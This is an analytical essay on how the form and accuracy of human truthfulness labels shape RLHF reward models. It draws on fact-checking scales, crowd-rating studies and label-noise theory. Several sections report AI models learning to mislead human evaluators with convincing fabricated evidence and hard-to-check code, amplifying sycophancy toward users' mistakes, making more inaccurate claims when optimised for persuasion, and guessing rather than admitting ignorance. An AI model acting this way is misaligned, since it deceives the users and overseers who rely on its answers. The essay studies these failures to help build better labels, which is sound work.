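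The distances between ratings on the scale can decide which of two claims gets the higher score. Suppose ten raters all call one claim "Half True", while six call another claim "True" and four call it "False".

| Numbers for the six levels, from "Pants on Fire" to "True" | Ten say "Half True" | Six say "True", four say "False" |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 4, 4.5, 5 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

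Both sets of numbers preserve the order of the levels, but the claims rank differently under each. The average also doesn't show that raters were unanimous about one claim and split over the other.

The median (the middle rating) and the most common rating don't require assumptions about the distances between ratings, but both discard information. Roitero and colleagues give an example of two claims, each rated by ten people. For the first, four choose "Pants on Fire" and six choose "False". For the second, six choose "False" and four choose "True". The median and the most common rating are "False" for both claims, although the second has more support. In their data, the average matched the experts better than either alternative, and using the most common rating tended to make false statements look true. Averaging is therefore a defensible shortcut if a developer tests whether the result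 changes when the ratings are assigned other plausible numbers.

Ordinal regression is a more careful method. It gives each claim a hidden score, s, and estimates the boundaries between levels from the ratings themselves:

P(rating is at level j or below) = σ(c_j − s)

Here σ is the same logistic function as in the Bradley–Terry model, and c_j is the boundary above level j. If raters hardly distinguish "Half True" from "Mostly True", the estimated boundaries will reflect that. But the method still places every claim on a single line, and a claim that is accurate but misleading may not belong on the same line as one that is slightly wrong.

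### Splitting truthfulness into parts

One response is to ask about each part separately. In *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021) gave the same 180 statements to 200 new crowdworkers, again with ten people rating each statement. The workers rated each statement's overall truthfulness, then said on a five-point scale how far they agreed that it was correct, neutral, comprehensible, precise, complete and informative, and that its speaker was trustworthy.

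For PolitiFact's statements, workers' average ratings of correctness had a correlation of 0.86 with their average ratings of overall truthfulness. Comprehensibility and neutrality were much less closely correlated with overall truthfulness. In a statistical model of the overall rating, correctness mattered more than ten times as much as any other part. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people asked about truthfulness think mainly about whether a statement is correct. But the speaker's trustworthiness mattered second most, so some workers may have judged the claim by the person who made it.

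Splitting the rating into parts did not bring it closer to the experts' verdicts. Soprano and colleagues combined the parts in several ways, even using the experts' answers to choose the weights, but no combination matched the verdicts better than the overall rating alone. Agreement between workers was as poor as before, with alphas between 0.02 and 0.08. The workers may not have thought hard about each part, since they spent an average of 85 seconds on overall truthfulness, which included finding a source, but less than ten seconds on any other question. Hosking and colleagues found that when people rate chatbot answers, a quick general impression can influence their ratings on questions that are meant to be separate.

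The researchers also trained a program to predict the experts' verdicts from the workers' ratings and searches. It picked the correct level on PolitiFact's six-level scale 56% of the time, compared with 17% for random guessing. Most of its success came from the wording of the searches and of the web pages that workers picked. It did almost as well with the overall rating as with all the parts. Each statement had ten ratings, so if some of them were among the training examples, the program could have recognised the statement from similar searches when tested on the others.

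Rating correctness and completeness separately helps show what is wrong with a statement. A statement that scores well on correctness but badly on completeness needs more context, while one with the opposite scores needs a correction. A single rating of "Half True" could mean either. A developer could use the separate ratings to reward the right repair. There is no evidence yet that crowdworkers identify the fault accurately, because the experts rated only overall truthfulness.

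### The forms that training data take

RLHF developers face the same choices when they design a label. The most common form, a forced choice between two answers, avoids the problem of distances between scores. A strict rater who would score two answers 2 and 3 will make the same choice as a lenient rater who would score them 4 and 5. But if both answers are false, one is still recorded as better, and if both are true and equally good, the rater has to invent a reason to prefer one.

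Raters who can mark a tie don't have to invent a reason to prefer one answer. A developer can count a tie as half a win for each answer, which trains the reward model to score the two alike. But the label is the same whether the rater thought both answers were excellent or both were wrong.

An overall score, such as 1 to 5, can show that both answers are bad, but it brings back the uneven distances between points and mixes accuracy with everything else the rater cares about. A separate accuracy score removes most of those other considerations, but the rater still has to decide how many small errors equal a large one and whether a misleading omission counts as an error. Marking individual sentences makes the rater's task more concrete and shows where the errors are. The developer must then decide how much each error counts when combining the marks into a reward.

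Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, compared two of these forms. They used T5-large, a language model that was small even then, to answer ambiguous factual questions from passages supplied with each question. Some workers marked the exact stretches of an answer that were irrelevant or repetitive, and those that were "incorrect or unverifiable" according to the passages, and noted any missing information. For comparison, workers from the same group chose the better of two answers overall or called a tie. Both tasks took about six minutes per question.

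Workers rarely agreed on where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to judge whole sentences. It gave +1 to a sentence with no factual error and −1 to a sentence with one. Two other reward models covered relevance and completeness. One policy learned from a weighted sum of all three rewards, and another learned from the ordinary preferences.

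Both methods made the answers more accurate. The factual reward model detected no error in 74.9% of sentences before this training, 78.1% after training on preferences, and 81.6% after training on the detailed marks. This comparison favours the policy trained on detailed marks, because the same reward model was used to train it, but human annotators who marked errors in 200 test examples ranked the three policies in the same order. The annotators also compared the two trained policies' answers as a whole. They preferred the answers from detailed marks in 30.5% of cases and those from preferences in 24.5%, and the rest were ties.

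So preferences do not always reward plausibility over truth. These workers had the relevant passages in front of them, several minutes to read, and instructions to base their choice on every error they could find. Because they could see factual errors, their choices penalised those errors. A rater who compares two chatbot answers from memory lacks these advantages.

The detailed labels were also easier for a reward model to learn. The model trained on preferences predicted which of two answers the workers chose only 57.2% of the time, while the completeness model was right on 70.9% of its own comparisons. The factual model was right about 77.8% of sentences, but this figure is not comparable with the others, because most sentences had no error and always predicting "no error" would also have scored well.

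Adding up marks for each sentence encourages a model to write more safe sentences, since each one earns another point. When Wu and colleagues removed the reward for relevance, the model's answers became about three-quarters longer and copied large parts of the passages. The model answered more directly without the factual reward, but it made up far more.

These results are from 2023, and models have changed greatly since then. Later researchers have also judged text in small pieces, Jain and colleagues by the sentence and Wilde and colleagues by the claim. Neither study repeats the comparison between detailed marks and preferences, so the size of the advantage for a current model is unknown.

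### Verdicts with no place on the scale

Workers who used the category "incorrect or unverifiable" applied it both to sentences that the passages contradicted and to sentences that the passages did not mention. Combining the two made sense for that task, because the model was supposed to rely on the passages. But the label then measured whether the passages supported a sentence, so workers could give it to a sentence that was true.

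Fact-checkers' scales have a similar gap. Both PolitiFact and the *Post* put the burden of proof on the speaker, and PolitiFact has no rating for a claim that nobody can prove. When the Reynolds Journalism Institute asked about adding one, the PolitiFact reporter Jon Greenberg replied that changing the scale would be "a big deal". The *Post*, though, had a "Verdict Pending" label for complex questions with good arguments on both sides. One advantage of ratings, according to Poynter, is that they force a reporter to reach a conclusion. Readers may well appreciate that, but in training data a forced conclusion looks the same as a confident one.

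Calling every unsupported claim false also leads to contradictions. No surviving record shows whether Shakespeare ever visited Italy. Under this rule, "Shakespeare visited Italy" and "Shakespeare never visited Italy" are both false, though one must be true. A reward model trained on such labels may learn to favor answers that avoid the topic, or, if its training data includes only one of the two sentences, it may learn that the other is correct.

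The rule also changes the measured error rate. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, of which the evidence supports 80, contradicts 8 and leaves 12 open. If all 80 supported sentences and 6 of the 12 open ones are true, the real error rate is 14%.

| What the developer does with the 12 open sentences | Measured error rate |
|---|---|
| Counts them as false | 20% |
| Counts them as true | 8% |
| Leaves them out | 9% |

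None of these figures is right, and a rule for the open sentences could make them right only by luck. Reporting the 12 separately would at least show how much is unknown.

"Unsupported", "disputed" and "cannot tell" also call for different responses. If a claim is unsupported, the model should say that it is guessing, or leave the claim out. If good sources dispute it, the model should report the disagreement. "Cannot tell" may mean only that the rater lacks the knowledge to judge the claim, and the developer should then send it to someone who knows the subject. Without these options, a rater who has no idea may choose the middle of the scale, so a score of 50 out of 100 could mean either that a claim is half true or that the rater does not know.

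### One question under four labels

Suppose a user asks whether Marie Curie shared her Nobel Prizes with anyone. She shared the 1903 physics prize with her husband, Pierre, and Henri Becquerel, and won the 1911 chemistry prize alone. A model could give any of these replies:

- **Misleading:** "She was the only winner of the 1911 chemistry prize."
- **Slightly wrong:** "She shared one of them. The 1903 physics prize also went to her husband, Pierre, and to Henri Becquerel. She won the chemistry prize alone in 1912."
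- **Ignorant:** "I don't know."

The misleading reply is literally true but suggests that she shared neither prize. The slightly wrong reply answers the question correctly but gets a year wrong. Suppose the rater knows all this, so that any difference in the labels comes from the label format and not from a failure to check.

| Form of label | Misleading | Slightly wrong | Ignorant | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
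| Forced choice of the better reply | Loses to both | Beats both | Beats the misleading reply | Slightly wrong, ignorant, misleading |
| The same choice, with ties allowed | Ties with the ignorant reply | Beats both | Ties with the misleading reply | Slightly wrong, then the other two |
| Accuracy score: 1 if nothing is false, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Misleading and ignorant, then slightly wrong |
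| Sentence marks: +1 if free of error, −1 if not, added up | +1 | +1 | +1 | All equal |

The rater's opinion of the replies is the same in every row. In the forced choice, the rater considers both the misleading and the ignorant reply poor, but narrowly prefers the ignorant one, which creates no false belief. When ties are allowed, the data no longer include that slight preference. On the accuracy score, the most useful reply ranks last because of one wrong digit, while a reply that contains no information gets full marks.

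The sentence marks depend on punctuation. If the slightly wrong reply ended "She won the chemistry prize alone. That was in 1912", it would have three correct sentences and one false one, and its total of +2 would rank it first. If the developer averaged the marks instead of adding them, the reply would rank last however the model divided its sentences.

An accuracy score with more levels could reverse the order again. A rater using PolitiFact's definitions might call the misleading reply "Half True", because it leaves out important details, and the slightly wrong one "Mostly True", as the Florida editor did with the polling number. "I don't know" would fit no level unless the rater treated it as a claim about the model's own knowledge, which a human can hardly check.

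To catch the misleading reply, a developer has to ask raters about it directly, for example whether a reply would leave the user with a false belief about what they asked. The misleading reply fails that test and the other two pass. Asking whether the reply answers the user's question then separates the slightly wrong reply from the ignorant one. If the developer also keeps the accuracy score, the wrong year still counts against the model, but the developer can decide how much.

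## What training does with errors in the labels

Raters will get some labels wrong, whatever form the labels take. The harm depends less on the number of errors than on whether they are random or systematic. Random errors, such as misclicks, are unrelated to what the answers contain. Systematic errors are caused by something in the answer, such as a confident tone, so a policy can learn to produce more of it.

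### Random errors

Suppose careful raters would always prefer the answer "Marie Curie" to the one about Linus Pauling, but a software fault swaps 25% of their labels at random. The labels then favor the Curie answer 75% of the time, so its reward is higher by ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.10. As in Wu's experiment, these random errors shrink the lead without reversing it. The policy also cannot exploit the fault, because no phrasing of the Pauling answer makes a swap more likely.

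Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reached a similar result for labels that mark single answers as right or wrong. They summarise the quality of such labels in one number:

J = share of right answers marked right − share of wrong answers marked right

In their mathematical model, training eliminates wrong answers whenever J is above zero. With J at 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with perfect labels but reaches the same result. With J at zero the policy learns nothing, and below zero it learns to give wrong answers. The researchers tested this by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs while corrupting the verdicts on whether its programs were correct. Its accuracy on new problems rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. The theory applies only to questions that the model already gets right sometimes, since training cannot reinforce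 a correct answer that never appears.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's scores on programming tests fell only slightly as the error rates in its training verdicts rose from 5% to 40%. Its best average score was 0.892 when 5% of right programs were marked wrong and 5% of wrong ones marked right, 0.869 when both rates were 30%, and 0.851 when both were 40%. At 50% the verdicts contained no information about correctness, yet the best score was still 0.781, so much of every score must have come from something other than the verdicts, presumably what the model could already do. Almost every figure comes from a single run.

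These experiments corrupted the verdicts at random and at fixed rates. Rad and colleagues point out that in practice the error rates may drift as the model and its judge change together. If they do, J indicates only which way training is heading at that moment.

### Errors that grow during training

A simple model can show how such a drift might happen. Suppose a rater compares a true answer with a false one. With probability c the rater checks the facts and chooses correctly. Otherwise the rater picks the more polished answer, which is the true one with probability q. Then:

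Chance that the label is right = c + (1 − c)q

This has the same form as the earlier formula for raters who sometimes recognise the better answer, but here both quantities can change as the policy learns. The table gives one invented example. The last column is for a policy that starts out equally likely to give either answer, with τ, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, set to 0.5.

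| Stage | c | q | Label is right | Lead of the true answer in reward | Odds of a true answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 | 9 to 1 |
| False answers become more polished | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 | 2.3 to 1 |
| They also become harder to check | 0.3 | 0.2 | 44% | −0.24 | 0.6 to 1 |

At first the labels are as accurate as with the software fault, so a developer who measured their accuracy only once could not tell the two cases apart. The software fault would leave 75% of the labels correct however long training continued, but in this case the reward favours the false answer in the last row of the table.

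There are two reasons to expect training to polish false answers more than true ones. A writer who does not have to stick to the facts can choose whichever details sound most convincing, while the true answer may be as bare as "Marie Curie". Training also removes the errors that raters recognise, which leaves the more convincing ones. Neither process requires the model to intend to mislead anyone. Training could instead improve true and false answers equally, in which case q would stay at 0.5.

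The table shows what raters would choose if the developer kept asking them about new answers. A developer who collects labels once and then trains for a long time relies on the reward model to extrapolate. If the reward model has learned to give polished answers higher scores, it will make the same mistakes as the raters on answers they never see.

### An experiment with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training has this effect. In one task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long text and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, a model of similar size wrote programs. Both tasks had reliable gold labels. Several people with no time limit had determined the answers to the reading questions, and the programming problems had an average of 34 tests each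 to check a program's output.

The policy trained on substitutes for those gold labels. For the reading questions, one reward model learned from people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from votes in Chatbot Arena. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who tried a couple of simple tests.

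People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or students, had three minutes for each reading question and could consult the text. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
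|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct than before in any of the three cases. After the first kind of training, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the reading answers. Their verdicts would have been worse training labels than coin tosses, which would have been wrong about half the time.

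The evaluators put in at least as much effort with the trained model as before. They spent slightly longer on its programs and tried slightly more tests. On the reading questions they used the full three minutes both times, but the texts averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which most people would need a quarter of an hour to read.

The evaluators' comments suggest that false answers had become more polished and harder to check. Before training, the reading model sometimes produced irrelevant made-up evidence or arguments for one answer and then the other. After training, its arguments were consistent, and evaluators found its made-up evidence, including statistics, convincing. The programming model produced more tangled code with fewer separate functions. Evaluators who could not follow the logic had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed. One program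 passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

When Wen and colleagues trained the models on the gold labels instead, correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong answers rose much less than it had with the imperfect rewards. So the problem was mainly the imperfect rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The missing story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and reran part of the reading experiment. They found that the reward model was given the question, the two possible answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It could therefore score how convincing the argument sounded but not whether the story supported it, so c in the simple model above was close to zero.

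The policy also saw little of each story, because the code cut it to 482 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened versions, it rated 86 to 88% of the shortened ones as lacking enough information to settle the question. In their reruns, the trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. A policy that cannot find the right answer can still earn more reward by arguing better for whichever answer it gives.

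The researchers then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. They also switched to Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and had the policy explain its reasoning before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training.

To separate the effects of these changes, Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the other improvements but removed the full story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the gain. In their rerun of the original experiment, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose, but in this test it did not. They attribute the earlier fall entirely to the missing information, but the older model or its instructions must have contributed too, because the information was also missing in this test.

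Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so they have not shown whether people would find the corrected model's wrong answers any less convincing. They also did not rerun the reading experiment with the reward model trained on verdicts about arguments, although they found that it too lacked the story. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens. That limit might have encouraged dense, unreadable code, but they did not test its effect.

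Wen and colleagues replied that they had withheld the text from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time cannot check a long article either. They added that judges in earlier experiments had not seen the whole text and that common training software also shortens long inputs, so developers with less computing power than the largest companies may face the same problem. They still call the effect unintended but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended.

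The first part of this reply is a fair description of hurried raters, but it does not explain why the policy should lack the story. Chandna and colleagues also note that the judges in earlier experiments had other ways to check an argument. The original paper was unclear too. An appendix table lists no text among the inputs to either the reward models or the policy, although the code did give the policy a shortened text.

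The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can produce answers that fool people when the reward comes from a judge without access to the facts, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so. It also exposes a problem that more careful raters cannot solve alone, because a standard reward model receives only the answers and the verdict, however long the rater spent checking. Unless the model learned the relevant facts in earlier training, or the developer provides the rater's evidence, it can predict the verdict only from how the answer looks.

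### Rewarding agreement

There is separate evidence that training can amplify systematic errors. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) studied factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the replies with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the endorsements scored higher on average than the corrections.

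Next, the researchers had the model write several replies to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on the questions where endorsements had scored higher, and less often on the others. The same reward can therefore make a model more truthful on most questions and less truthful on a large minority. The 30 to 40% figure may not hold for ordinary conversations, because the researchers had told the model which side to take.

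True answers can score higher on average and still become less common after training, because the exponential in the policy update weights the highest scores so heavily. Suppose every true answer scores 1, while 99% of false answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5 because they are unusually persuasive. If the policy starts out equally likely to answer truly or falsely, training with τ at 1 makes true answers slightly more likely than false ones. Lowering τ to 0.5, which strengthens the training, makes false answers about 30 times as likely as true ones. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this kind to prove that stronger training can reverse the direction of the effect.

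They also derive the smallest penalty for agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. The penalty applies only when the user is mistaken, so the developer must know which beliefs are false and be able to detect agreement reliably.

OpenAI encountered the problem in a released product. On 25 April 2025 it rolled out an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

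This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI's early assessment, published in its fuller account of 2 May, was that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the account doesn't show how much the clicks contributed.

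The tests before release had also failed to stop the update. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the new version liked it, while some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' judgment and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval was a poor test because the company had just added the same kind of judgment to the reward. If people like being agreed with, both the reward and the test will favour a model that agrees.

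ChatGPT users who give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down are also judging replies to their own messages. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that this makes the bias worse, because someone who holds a misconception is likely to prefer a reply that shares it. Chandna and colleagues likewise distinguish users' feedback from hired annotators', and accept that optimising for users has led real products to mislead people. But the GPT-4o episode mainly concerned tone and judgment, and OpenAI did not report in its account whether the model also made more factual errors.

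### Rewarding persuasion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured factual errors. In three experiments, nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with AI models instructed to persuade them. The researchers used an AI system with web search to rate the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims from these conversations. On a sample of claims, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

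For some conversations, the researchers trained a reward model to predict how far a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. The reward did not depend on whether the reply was accurate. In two open-weight Llama models, choosing replies this way increased the average change in opinion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points.

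The difference between two versions of GPT-4o was much larger. The version from March 2025 moved opinions by 3.50 points more than the one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.53 points lower. OpenAI trained the two versions differently but had not published the details, so we cannot tell from the comparison which part of the training was responsible.

False claims do not seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not persuade people any better. The number of factual claims mattered more. Of the eight strategies the researchers tried, telling models to use facts and evidence made them the most persuasive, but it also lowered the share of accurate claims from the March version of GPT-4o to 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions.

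The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The average across all conditions was 5.6 claims, with 16.0% inaccurate. That is about 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with 0.9. A reward that favours making more claims and does not penalise errors can therefore make a model less accurate, even if it never scores a false claim above a true one.

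Training models to be persuasive did not always make them less accurate. When the researchers trained the Llama models to imitate the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, the share of accurate claims rose by 4.89 percentage points, while persuasiveness hardly changed. The models were also told to argue for one side, so where training did reduce accuracy, the size of the loss may differ for a model answering an ordinary factual question.

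### Rewarding guesses

Even error-free labels can encourage false answers if answering "I don't know" earns no credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing is always the better strategy. A model with a 10% chance of naming someone's birthday correctly would score 0.1 points on average for guessing and none for abstaining.

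Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave some, but under its scoring guide such a reply might earn less than a fair answer containing false information. Four of the ten used language models for at least some of the grading, and these graders may occasionally mark a confident wrong answer as correct. The argument about tests applies equally to any training reward that uses the same scoring.

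The researchers propose telling the model how confident it must be to answer. With a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. If the model is 60% sure, the expected score for answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should decline. If it is 80% sure, the expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer.

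The accuracy score that gave "I don't know" full marks in the Curie example has the opposite fault because a model could earn a perfect score by never answering. The penalty avoids both problems only if the grader can recognise wrong answers. If it accepts many of them, guessing may again score higher than saying "I don't know".

Preference pairs can reward guessing too. Suppose a rater compares a specific but false answer with "I don't know". A rater who checks the answer chooses "I don't know", while one who doesn't check chooses the false answer because it looks more helpful. If raters check 30% of the time, the false answer wins 70% of the comparisons and its reward ends up 0.85 higher. The false answer doesn't need to be better written than another attempt at the question, because it is compared only with an admission of ignorance.

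### When imperfect labels still improve truthfulness

Training on imperfect labels can still make models much more accurate. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which RLHF and similar methods made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which many raters can recognise without research. Wu, Hu and colleagues found that training on ordinary preferences made answers more accurate when raters had the relevant passages in front of them. In the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, accuracy rose by 23 percentage points even though the reward model was imperfect and trained on general preferences.

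In the simple model of a rater who sometimes checks, the reward favours the true answer whenever the label is right more than half the time. That requires:

q > (0.5 − c) / (1 − c)

If raters check 10% of the time, the reward favours the truth only if the more polished answer is the true one in at least 44% of pairs. If they check 30% of the time, that threshold falls to 29%. If they check more than half the time, the reward favours the truth however polished the false answers become.

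This condition must hold for each kind of error separately, because raters do not choose pairs to check at random. Suppose half of all false answers look suspicious and the other half look sound. Raters check 90% of the pairs with a suspicious answer. In the rest they pick the more polished answer, which is true half the time, so 95% of these labels are right. They check only 20% of the pairs in which the false answer looks sound. If the more polished answer is true in only a fifth of the rest, 36% of these labels are right. Training would then remove the suspicious errors but encourage the ones that look sound, even though raters check 55% of all pairs and get about 66% of all labels right.

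A developer can look for this by drawing random pairs of answers from the current policy and having someone carefully establish which answer in each pair is more accurate. Comparing these results with the ordinary labels and the reward model's scores would show whether the labels and the scores still tend to rank the more accurate answer higher. The developer should do this separately for different subjects and kinds of claim, and repeat it as training continues. A sample of 400 pairs gives a margin of error of about five percentage points, enough to distinguish both the 60% and the 44% in the earlier table from 50%.

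## Expert raters and aggregated crowds

A developer who suspects that raters are rewarding plausible errors can hire better raters or more of them. Better raters may know the subject, search more skillfully, spend more time on each item and agree on what "accurate" means. Only subject knowledge is hard to give to other raters, since a developer can pay them for more time and write clearer instructions. A larger group of ordinary raters may know no more than one of them does, but some of their mistakes will cancel out.

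### Crowds against professional fact-checkers

Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, compared expert and crowd ratings of 207 news articles. Facebook supplied the articles, using software that favoured widely shared stories, civic and health topics, and content that looked misleading. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article online. The crowd was 1,128 Americans, who each read only the headlines and opening lines of 20 articles and spent an average of 36 seconds per article. Everybody rated the articles on seven scales related to accuracy, and the researchers averaged the seven ratings.

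The three fact-checkers' ratings had an average correlation of 0.62 with one another. When they chose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three agreed on 49% of the articles and each gave a different answer on 9%. The researchers then formed small crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans. When the crowd could see who had published the article, the average rating of eight people had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and the average of 22 people had a correlation of 0.66.

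The crowd of 22 seems to have overtaken the professionals, but 0.66 is its correlation with an average of three fact-checkers, while 0.62 is the correlation between two individuals. An average is less noisy than any single rating, so it's easier to match. A rough correction is:

Correlation with one checker = 0.66 × √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.57

The crowd nearly matched the professionals, which is impressive for people who did no research. Ten raters cost about $0.90 per article. Individuals often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well. A crowd of 26 correctly sorted articles into "true" and "not true" 83% of the time when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, and 74% when they had not.

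Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Moderating with the Mob*, got a less favourable result. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles, all within 72 hours of publication. As a professional benchmark, they used the rate at which one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others, 72.8%. Crowds that simply voted stayed below 63%, and crowds limited to people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. The best machine-learning methods for combining the ratings reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles in that test.

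Two of the researchers compared the studies in a later article, *A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021), and pointed to three differences.

| | Allen and colleagues | Godel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Mainstream and low-quality | Only low-quality sites known for false stories |
| Age of the articles | Often months or years | Under 72 hours |
| What the crowd read | Headline and opening lines | Full article |

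Each difference could have made the second task harder. People can often use a publisher's reputation to tell a sound article from a bad one, but that doesn't work if every publisher has a poor reputation. They may remember that an old story turned out to be false, but nobody has yet investigated a story from this morning. A full article also has more room than a headline to make a false claim convincing. Because the two studies differ in all these ways at once and also score the crowd differently, comparing them can't show how much each difference mattered.

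Rating chatbot answers is more like the second task. Both answers in a preference pair often come from the same model, so raters can't use the source to tell which is better. The answers are also new, so no fact-checker has looked at them. The good results from the first study therefore probably overstate how well a crowd would judge a preference pair.

### What averaging removes

Suppose five raters judge whether a claim is true, and each is right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

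10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

Five mediocre raters are therefore right about 84% of the time, and 25 of them would be right about 98% of the time. But real raters find the same claims difficult. Suppose three-quarters of the claims are easy, and each rater judges 90% of those correctly. The other quarter are false claims that sound true or true claims that sound false, and each rater judges only 10% of those correctly. Each rater is still right 70% of the time overall.

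| Number of raters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 75% |
| 25 | 98% | 75% |

The five raters correct nearly all of one another's mistakes on the easy claims, so adding more raters would help little there. On the difficult quarter of claims, a larger crowd only makes the wrong verdict more consistent. A reward model trained on those votes would learn to score the wrong answer higher, by about 2.2 if the votes split 90–10 in its favor.

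Choosing a varied crowd can make some errors cancel out that a more uniform crowd would share. Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2021), in *Can the Crowd Judge Truthfulness?*, cite two experiments in which crowdworkers were more lenient towards statements from their own political party. Mixing parties should offset that bias. It would not help with the question about the first person to win two Nobel Prizes, because Democrats and Republicans are equally likely to wrongly answer Linus Pauling.

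Raters who consult the same source also stop being independent. Roitero and colleagues review an experiment in which about 73% of workers used PolitiFact's website to judge statements that PolitiFact had already checked. Unsurprisingly, their averaged verdicts agreed well with PolitiFact's. For their own study, the researchers chose 60 statements about COVID-19 from early 2020, for which workers were less likely to find a ready-made answer. The averaged verdicts still agreed well with the experts'. The researchers repeated the task over four months with new and returning workers, and Soprano's *In Crowd Veritas* (2023) reports that the judgments improved over time. Experience may have helped, but so may the growing number of published corrections.

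Hiring only the most capable members of the public seems to save money more than it improves the result. When Allen and colleagues restricted the crowd to people with above-average political knowledge, or to those who did well on a test of careful reasoning, it needed about half as many people to agree with the fact-checkers as well as they agreed with one another. But with 26 people in each crowd, the selected crowds were not significantly better than the mixed one, probably because averaging had already removed most of the noise that selection would have removed.

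### Knowledge that a search engine cannot supply

People without specialist knowledge do poorly on specialist questions even when they have ample time and a search engine. David Rein and colleagues showed this in 2023 with GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions to be hard to answer with a web search. Other specialists, who had a doctorate in the same field or were working towards one, answered 65% correctly. Skilled people from other fields answered 34% correctly, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They could search the web freely and spent more than half an hour on each question on average.

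After half an hour of searching, the outsiders scored about nine points above guessing, and the specialists' training put them about 31 points higher still. The gap would be smaller for everyday questions, since the writers were trying to produce questions that outsiders would get wrong. The specialists' score is less reassuring, because it rose only to 74% even after the researchers discounted clear mistakes that the specialists recognised in retrospect. On the remaining questions, a developer would have different answers from two specialists and could not tell from the labels who was right.

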